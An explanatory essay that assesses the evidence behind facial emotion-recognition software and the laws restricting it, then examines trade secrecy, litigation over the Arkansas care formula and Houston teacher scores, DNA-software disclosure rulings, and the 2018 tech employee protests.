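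Context can also make a reading more reliable. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Scientific American (*A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*) that software could measure how severe a patient's depression was during a clinical interview. In that setting, the patient has come for help, the questions are known, and a clinician can check the result. Cohn doesn't think software could pick out depressed people on the street, and he rejects the idea that each expression has one meaning.

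The most attractive use is in cars. Affectiva, which sells emotion-measuring software, promised safer driving by monitoring the "emotions, cognitive states, and reactions" of drivers and passengers. The Uber crash in Arizona, in which the safety driver was distracted, shows the appeal. But software can detect a driver's eyes leaving the road by classifying a movement, without inferring how the driver feels. The good case for monitoring attention therefore gives little support to the rest of what Affectiva promised, and Whittaker and colleagues saw little evidence that such systems worked across different people and cultures.

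### How often people make the expected face

The fullest review of whether facial movements reveal emotions appeared as an accepted manuscript two months after the AI Now 2018 Report. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether they make it only when they feel that emotion. It assessed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

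For the first question, they drew on a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 47 studies covering 3,599 people. The studies exposed people to something meant to provoke an emotion and recorded their faces. According to the manuscript, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so the face accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in emotion.

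Studies outside the laboratory produced similar results. In one, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters gave a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly marks real happiness. All eight were interacting with other people at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way, and whether they had an audience predicted the smile better than their own ratings of how happy they were.

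It is largely unknown whether people make the face only when they feel the emotion, because most studies do not report how often they make it at other times. That number matters a great deal to anyone buying the software. Barrett told The Times (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, an article reposted by Pocket, gives 35%, including partial scowls. Suppose that software detects scowls perfectly and that workers are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments. The table shows how much the results depend on how often people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

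| | Scowls in 5% of other moments | Scowls in 1% of other moments |
|---|---|---|
| Angry moments with a scowl | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Other moments with a scowl | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Share of scowls that show anger | 36% | 74% |

In both cases the software misses three-quarters of the anger. In one case it is also wrong about most of the scowls it finds.

Ekman's defenders can fairly reply that nobody can observe an emotion directly. The studies relied on people's own reports, on observers' judgments, or on the assumption that a film or an electric shock had produced the intended feeling. If those measures are poor, the true link between face and feeling may be stronger than 0.32. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also found that people made most of the expected faces more often than chance would predict. They conclude that faces carry some information about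 emotion, but that it is too limited and too dependent on context to diagnose one.

The popular belief in standard expressions may come partly from acting. The expressions people pose for researchers look much more like Ekman's faces than spontaneous expressions do. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 categories of emotion, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

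Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticise research for still relying on posed faces. They also think it confuses three things: how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others respond to the expression itself, whatever the feeling. The same confusion affects commercial software. A model that scores well on posed photographs has learned to recognise posed expressions, so a buyer can learn little from it about what an employee in a meeting feels.

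### Six million videos

The best evidence on the other side comes from videos of everyday life. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries. One neural network, a type of model that learns from examples, labelled the faces with 16 expressions, such as "amusement", "pain" and "triumph". Another identified the social context, such as a wedding, a practical joke or weightlifting. The researchers then looked at which expressions went with which contexts, and found that about 70% of the pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world.

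A system that identifies weightlifting in a video might have relied partly on the weightlifter's face, which would make the result circular. To guard against this, the researchers identified the contexts of 3 million of the videos from titles and descriptions alone. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

The study's weak point is its labels, which came from English-speaking raters in India. They gave 273,599 ratings to 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. Barrett objected that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing what they saw, such as a scowl. The network then applied those emotion words to faces around the world. The study is still good evidence that people in many countries move their faces in similar ways at similar events, which is more than Ekman's harshest critics would expect. It doesn't show what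 those people felt, and Cowen said, "we're not claiming to infer that."

Later work dealt with part of the problem by including raters from several cultures. Researchers at Hume AI, which makes emotion-measuring software, asked 5,833 participants in six countries to imitate the expressions in 4,659 photographs and to rate them in their own language for 48 emotions and mental states (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*). The researchers used a model to identify 28 dimensions of meaning from 423,193 imitations. However, participants were still describing what a face means to someone looking at it, and the faces were again posed.

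*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to testing the link between expressions and feelings. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This supports the defenders' view that six categories are too few and that a richer description of the face captures more. But a difference found across 45,000 videos may still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment, which is what an employer or a teacher would want to know.

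Adding context should help, but it raises the question of how much the face contributes. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a close-up of a woman's face that seems to show one emotion until the reader learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. Someone who knew only the result could have guessed how she felt without seeing her face.

### The airport programme

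At American airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) acted on the claim that emotions predict conduct. From 2007 it deployed officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and send suspicious ones for extra screening. Barrett and colleagues report that the agency trained its staff to use the facial expressions in question. By 2012 it had about 3,000 such officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the program.

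The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended limiting the funding. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies. People who judged by behaviour alone spotted deception 54% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were open to interpretation. Individual officers sent anywhere from 0 to 26 passengers for screening per 160 hours of work.

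The government had a study that supported the programme, comparing 23,265 passengers whom officers picked by behaviour with 71,589 picked at random. More of the first group had forged documents or otherwise counted as high-risk. But the officers knew which group each passenger was in, so they may have searched the first group more thoroughly. Research on a similar programme abroad suggests another explanation. Passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely to be questioned further, but the difference disappeared when researchers compared them with passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers concluded that the officers had been profiling.

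The TSA later sent GAO 178 sources to support a revised list of 36 signs. In 2017 GAO found that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence and that the other three supported only eight of the signs. The TSA ended the separate programme that year and moved the officers to ordinary screening.

GAO reviewed officers, not software, and considered automated methods more promising, though at an early stage. A camera doesn't get tired and can catch movements too brief for an officer to notice. However, the research found only weak correlations between lying and most of the signs, including fidgeting and lack of eye contact. Measuring such weak signs more precisely will not catch many liars. The trial is therefore evidence against any product that claims to detect guilt from nervousness, though it is stronger evidence against the officers' ability to do so.

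### Laws on identity and laws on emotion

Whittaker and colleagues called affect recognition a "subclass" of facial recognition, but it doesn't have to identify anyone or use a face. The two often use the same cameras, and they are most dangerous together, when a system links a mood to a named person. But a shop can scan for unhappy customers without identifying any of them, so a law on identification might not cover it. Other systems use the voice. Whittaker and colleagues described voice assistants that listened for emotion in speech, and HireVue continued to assess applicants' tone of voice after it dropped facial analysis in 2021, following criticism from scholars and civil rights groups.

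California's legislators faced this problem of definition in AB 1883, a bill on workplace surveillance. An early draft defined facial recognition as analysing a worker's features to "identify, verify, or track" them, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The draft covered emotion recognition separately. Legislators later removed the limits on facial recognition and on identifying people by their walk but kept the limit on emotion recognition, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). If they had treated emotion recognition as a type of facial recognition, they might have removed that limit too.

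California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The law forbids employers, including public bodies, from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce a penalty of up to $500 for each violation (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Some aviation, space and defence work is exempt where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary. The law should take effect in January 2027, as California bills signed this year usually do.

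The ban may not cover job applicants, the people HireVue assessed. It protects "employees", defined as people an employer employs, and doesn't mention applicants. The safety clause is also unclear. A California State Assembly committee described an earlier version that allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotions. The final text permits a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read that as permission to monitor drivers' emotions for safety, while a union could argue that safety tools still may not use AI to infer emotions, and a court may have to decide.

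*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a new ban on disciplining or dismissing a worker solely on the basis of AI. This companion measure bears on AI Now's worry about contesting a reading because it gives the worker a person to argue with, although a manager who trusts the software may not listen.

The European Union acted earlier, banning emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions from February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The St. Thomas system would now be illegal in the EU. The Act lists emotion recognition separately from remote biometric identification, which avoids the "subclass" problem. It regulates other uses of emotion recognition as high-risk but allows them, so police can still use it on suspects, although Whittaker and colleagues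 had named policing among the uses that worried them most. In 2019 the AI Now Institute went further and called for a ban on affect recognition in all important decisions about people's lives.

### What would settle the dispute

Better tests could settle much of the scientific argument about affect recognition, but some of the disagreement is about power, and no experiment will end that. An employee may not want an employer to know how she feels, even if the software is right.

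To test whether faces reveal emotions, researchers would need to film people in ordinary life, ask them soon afterwards how they had felt, and try the software on people and places not in its training data. They would also need to publish how often the software labelled people as angry when they said they were calm, which most studies leave out. They should compare the software with a version that receives the context but not the face, since equal accuracy would mean that the face adds nothing.

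Claims about conduct need a different test. A hiring company could score every applicant, hide the scores from managers, and a year later compare the scores with the performance of the people hired. To test driver monitoring, a haulage firm could add emotion-reading software to a random half of the lorries that already have inattention alarms, then compare the number of crashes in each half.

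## Trade secrets and employee protest as ways to hold companies to account

Outsiders can run tests like these only if the software's owner lets them, and in 2018 vendors to government often refused, citing trade secrecy. Where the law gave the public no access, employees sometimes supplied the information. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that whistleblowers, who told journalists about secret projects, had largely driven that year's protests at technology companies. They asked vendors to waive trade secrecy when they sell to government, and companies to protect employees who object, organise or blow the whistle.

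### The Arkansas home-care formula

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a state programme that pays for help at home. A nurse assessed her and allotted 56 hours a week. In 2016 an assessor entered her details into a laptop, and the software allotted 32. Her condition had not improved, and nobody explained the cut.

The software used about 60 items from a long questionnaire to sort people into categories, each worth a certain number of hours of care. For some people, a single point on one item changed their care by dozens of hours a month. Disabled people who sued the state alleged that the new system had cut their care by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state argued that nurses' judgments had been open to favouritism and that the formula was more objective, according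 to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Officials also said many people had gained hours, but the people in the programme said the state couldn't produce the figures.

During a federal lawsuit, the formula's designer, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, reviewed one plaintiff's numbers. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, which disadvantaged about 19% of the people in the programme. Fries later said that the choice between versions was marginal and not an error. But the vendor acknowledged that it had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours.

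State officials had noticed neither problem. Lawyers discovered them only during the litigation, after carefully examining the code and its documentation, according to the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018). The state's appeals process had helped few people, and at one stage nine of the 196 who appealed against a decision won.

Whittaker and colleagues wrote that the plaintiffs had won a ruling that the programme was "erroneous and unconstitutional". The state court's ruling of May 2018 was narrower. Judge Wendell Griffen found that the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change, and he barred the formula until the state had properly adopted a rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The department adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula, and a week after the ruling Griffen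 ordered it to explain why he should not hold it in contempt for doing so, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned his decision by 5–2, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

Arkansas then moved to a simpler system that still used algorithms. It found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their help before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side. The state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a lawsuit over these cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). Inspecting the first system had exposed coding errors, but it could not settle how much care Arkansas should pay for, and the simpler system could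 make harsher cuts.

### The Houston teachers' scores

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from a private company, SAS. It compared the progress of each teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest rating, so a meaningless difference, such as that between −2.01 and −1.99, could change a teacher's rating. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it removed between 20% and 25% of them a year.

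SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to do so. Whittaker and colleagues reported that no district employee could explain or reproduce them. The union's expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but only under what the AI Now Institute called "extreme constraints", and could not reproduce the scores either. To correct even a known mistake, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

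The union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) Judge Stephen Smith let one of its four claims go to trial. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested, and an appeals court ruled that this was unfair. Smith thought teachers likewise needed a way to check the scores that could end their careers.

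The judge rejected the claim that the scores were irrational. The constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the union's experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The ruling therefore protected a teacher's right to find out whether SAS had calculated her score correctly, but gave her no right to a better measure of teaching.

Houston settled the case before trial, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as grounds for dismissal (Education Week, 2017). The union's parent body, the American Federation of Teachers, said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

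### The case for a waiver and the vendors' reply

Whittaker and colleagues wanted governments to demand a waiver of trade secrecy before signing a contract. The timing makes sense because the vendor wants the business and the agency can still go elsewhere, whereas a few years later the agency may depend on the software. Smith's ruling leads to a similar bargain, in which a company may keep its code secret but a government may not dismiss people on the basis of it. The school district had argued that the teachers had no right "to put SAS out of business" by forcing it to publish its secrets. Smith replied that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. A waiver clause would settle the dispute over secrecy before anyone lost a job.

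A waiver from vendors would not cover every case. Idaho built its own formula for disability care, cut some people's funds by as much as 42%, and refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit revealed that the state had started with deeply flawed data and thrown most of it away. A right to inspect also achieves little if nobody uses it. Los Angeles County adopted software to predict which children were in danger, and reviewed it only after the death of a child it had failed to flag. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's policy director, said in MuckRock's *AI Now report urges government, industry, and public work together to strengthen* that it usually takes "some PR nightmare" for a government to end a contract with a vendor.

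Vendors reasonably reply that software can take years to develop and that a competitor who sees the code can copy it. Disclosure may also help people cheat, since a claimant who knows which answers bring more hours can exaggerate them. A court or an auditor could avoid both risks by reviewing the software in confidence, and could still find the errors. The risk of cheating also depends on the system, because a suspect who reads the code of a DNA program cannot change the DNA he has already left on a gun.

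Fries made a different argument, that most people do not need to understand such a formula. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said, and at some point the public has to trust the experts who designed it. But people can see when a washing machine fails to clean their clothes, while Dobbs had no way to tell whether her 32 hours were a mistake or a harsh policy correctly applied.

### How much access is enough

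Idaho went furthest towards openness. In 2019 it became the first state to pass a law on the transparency of pretrial risk assessment tools, which help judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial (EPIC, *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments*, 2019). Anyone may inspect the data and documents that the builder used to develop or validate a tool. Defendants may review all the calculations behind their own scores (Counsel Stack, *Idaho Code § 19-1910*, 2026). The builder cannot use trade secrecy to block requests for this material in a court case (Pocket Law, *Section 19-1910 Pretrial risk assessment tools*, 2019).

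The bill's sponsor explained in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the original version would have made the source code public and required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it. The final law doesn't mention source code or require such proof.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court chose the confidential review that vendors say is enough. Prosecutors had relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too small or complex for traditional methods. It estimates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did. The program linked Pickett to a revolver police found after a fatal shooting. His lawyers asked for the source code, but the trial judge refused.

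The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that defendants who show a specific need for the code may have an expert examine it under a protective order, which forbids the expert from sharing it. The judges noted that earlier reviews had found significant errors in a breathalyser's code and had shown that New York City's DNA software, already used in thousands of prosecutions, was unreliable. They also cited coding errors in STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele. The makers of STRmix (2021) replied that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about their program.

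A federal appeals court took the opposite view of TrueAllele in March 2026, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. It held that the defendant did not need the source code because others had already tested the program. TrueAllele had undergone 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and five unrelated programs had produced a similar result, according to the National Law Review. TrueAllele's false-positive rate was 0.005%, compared with 2–6% for human analysts.

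The decision fits a wider pattern. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, reports in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that judges had admitted TrueAllele evidence after a challenge more than fifty times and that nine appeals courts had upheld its reliability. That count leaves out Pickett's case, in which the court ordered disclosure without endorsing the program. The federal court's territory includes New Jersey, so a defendant there may now have a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court.

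Whittaker and colleagues had been more optimistic about judges, writing that the "vast majority" had put constitutional and civil rights ahead of the risk to a vendor's secrets. They based this on five case studies, which are too few to show how judges in general would rule.

Testing DNA software without seeing its code makes sense, because a laboratory can mix samples from known people and check whether the program identifies them. A program with a low average error rate could still fail on unusual mixtures, which is a good reason to allow a confidential review of the code as well. But nobody knows the correct number of care hours for Tammy Dobbs or the true quality of a Houston teacher, so the only way to check those results is to redo the calculation, which requires the formula and the data. The case for waiving trade secrecy is therefore stronger for benefits and employment than for forensic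 science.

Confidential review can work if the expert gets everything needed to reproduce the result, which Houston's expert did not. Such review also helps only people who have a lawyer and can find an expert. Idaho's rule that defendants may see the calculations behind their own scores is probably more useful in ordinary cases, because defendants do not first have to prove that they need the calculations.

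### The protests of 2018

People can sue a company only over conduct they know about. In March 2018, journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, building AI to analyse footage for the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme. Employees protested with support from researchers and human rights organisations, and in June Google announced that it would abandon the project.

That month the US government was separating immigrant children from their parents at the border. Whittaker and colleagues write that employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce petitioned their companies to end contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The news story the report cites about Salesforce concerned a different agency, Customs and Border Protection. Amazon employees also asked their company to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

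In the largest protest, 20,000 Google workers around the world walked out in early November. They had five demands, including an end to unequal pay and opportunity, an employee representative on the board, and an end to forced arbitration in cases of sexual harassment and discrimination. Forced arbitration requires employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A week later Google dropped it for sexual harassment but kept it for discrimination. Facebook, Square, eBay and Airbnb soon made similar changes.

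| Protest | Main demand | Response by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff, Project Maven | End work on drone surveillance | Google said it would abandon the project |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce staff | End contracts with immigration agencies | Whittaker and colleagues report no concession |
| Amazon staff, facial recognition | Stop selling it to police | An executive told staff that Amazon felt "really great" about the product |
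| Google walkout | Five demands on pay, power and harassment | Google ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment only |

Whittaker and colleagues saw the protests as a hopeful model because many engineers have considerable bargaining power, which they can use when regulators and courts do nothing. The walkout partly supports this view, since it won a concession within a week, while Google had dismissed a shareholder proposal that year to tie executives' pay to progress on diversity. But Amazon and Microsoft depended on engineers too, and their employees' petitions got much less, so bargaining power can't fully explain Google's retreat from Maven.

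Employees' power to hold companies to account is also unevenly distributed. In 2018 Google had more contract workers than direct employees for the first time, and the contractors had less job security and fewer benefits. The organisers of the walkout put these workers' needs at the centre of their demands, which suggests that they saw the problem. A company can replace a cleaner or a content moderator much more easily than a machine learning specialist, though it can dismiss the specialist too if it is willing to accept the consequences. Where employees' power depends on scarce skills, it will weaken when those skills become easier to find.

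Others object that elected governments, not Google's engineers, should decide what a country needs for its defence, and that employees with different politics could use the same tactics to stop work on a public health programme. This objection has some force, but it is weaker when the work is secret, because voters can't judge a project they have never heard of. The government can also hire another company if one withdraws from a contract, which makes the protest less undemocratic but also less effective.

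### A right to refuse

The fifth recommendation in the AI Now 2018 Report avoids part of this problem, because it would let individual employees decline work on a project without requiring the company to cancel it. Colleagues who supported the project could continue working on it, and so could the government. Whittaker and colleagues named military and policing contracts as work that conscientious objectors should be able to refuse. They also asked for employees to have a right to know what they are working on, which they need before they can object. An engineer who improves an image recognition program may not know that the Pentagon will use it to analyse drone footage.

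A right to refuse an assignment is different from the freedom to resign and from whistleblower protection. Employees who resign give up their salary and usually any further access to information about the project. Whistleblower protection covers employees who tell outsiders about a project, but it would not necessarily allow them to turn down the next assignment. Employees who refuse an assignment may keep their jobs and say nothing in public, which protects their conscience but leaves outsiders no better informed.

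Whittaker and colleagues asked companies to grant these protections themselves. But a company can withdraw a promise not to punish objectors, or claim that it dismissed someone for another reason. A legal right enforceable in court would protect employees better. Forced arbitration can also keep problems hidden, because arbitrators usually hear cases in private. The Arkansas coding errors and Houston's unchecked scores became public through lawsuits.
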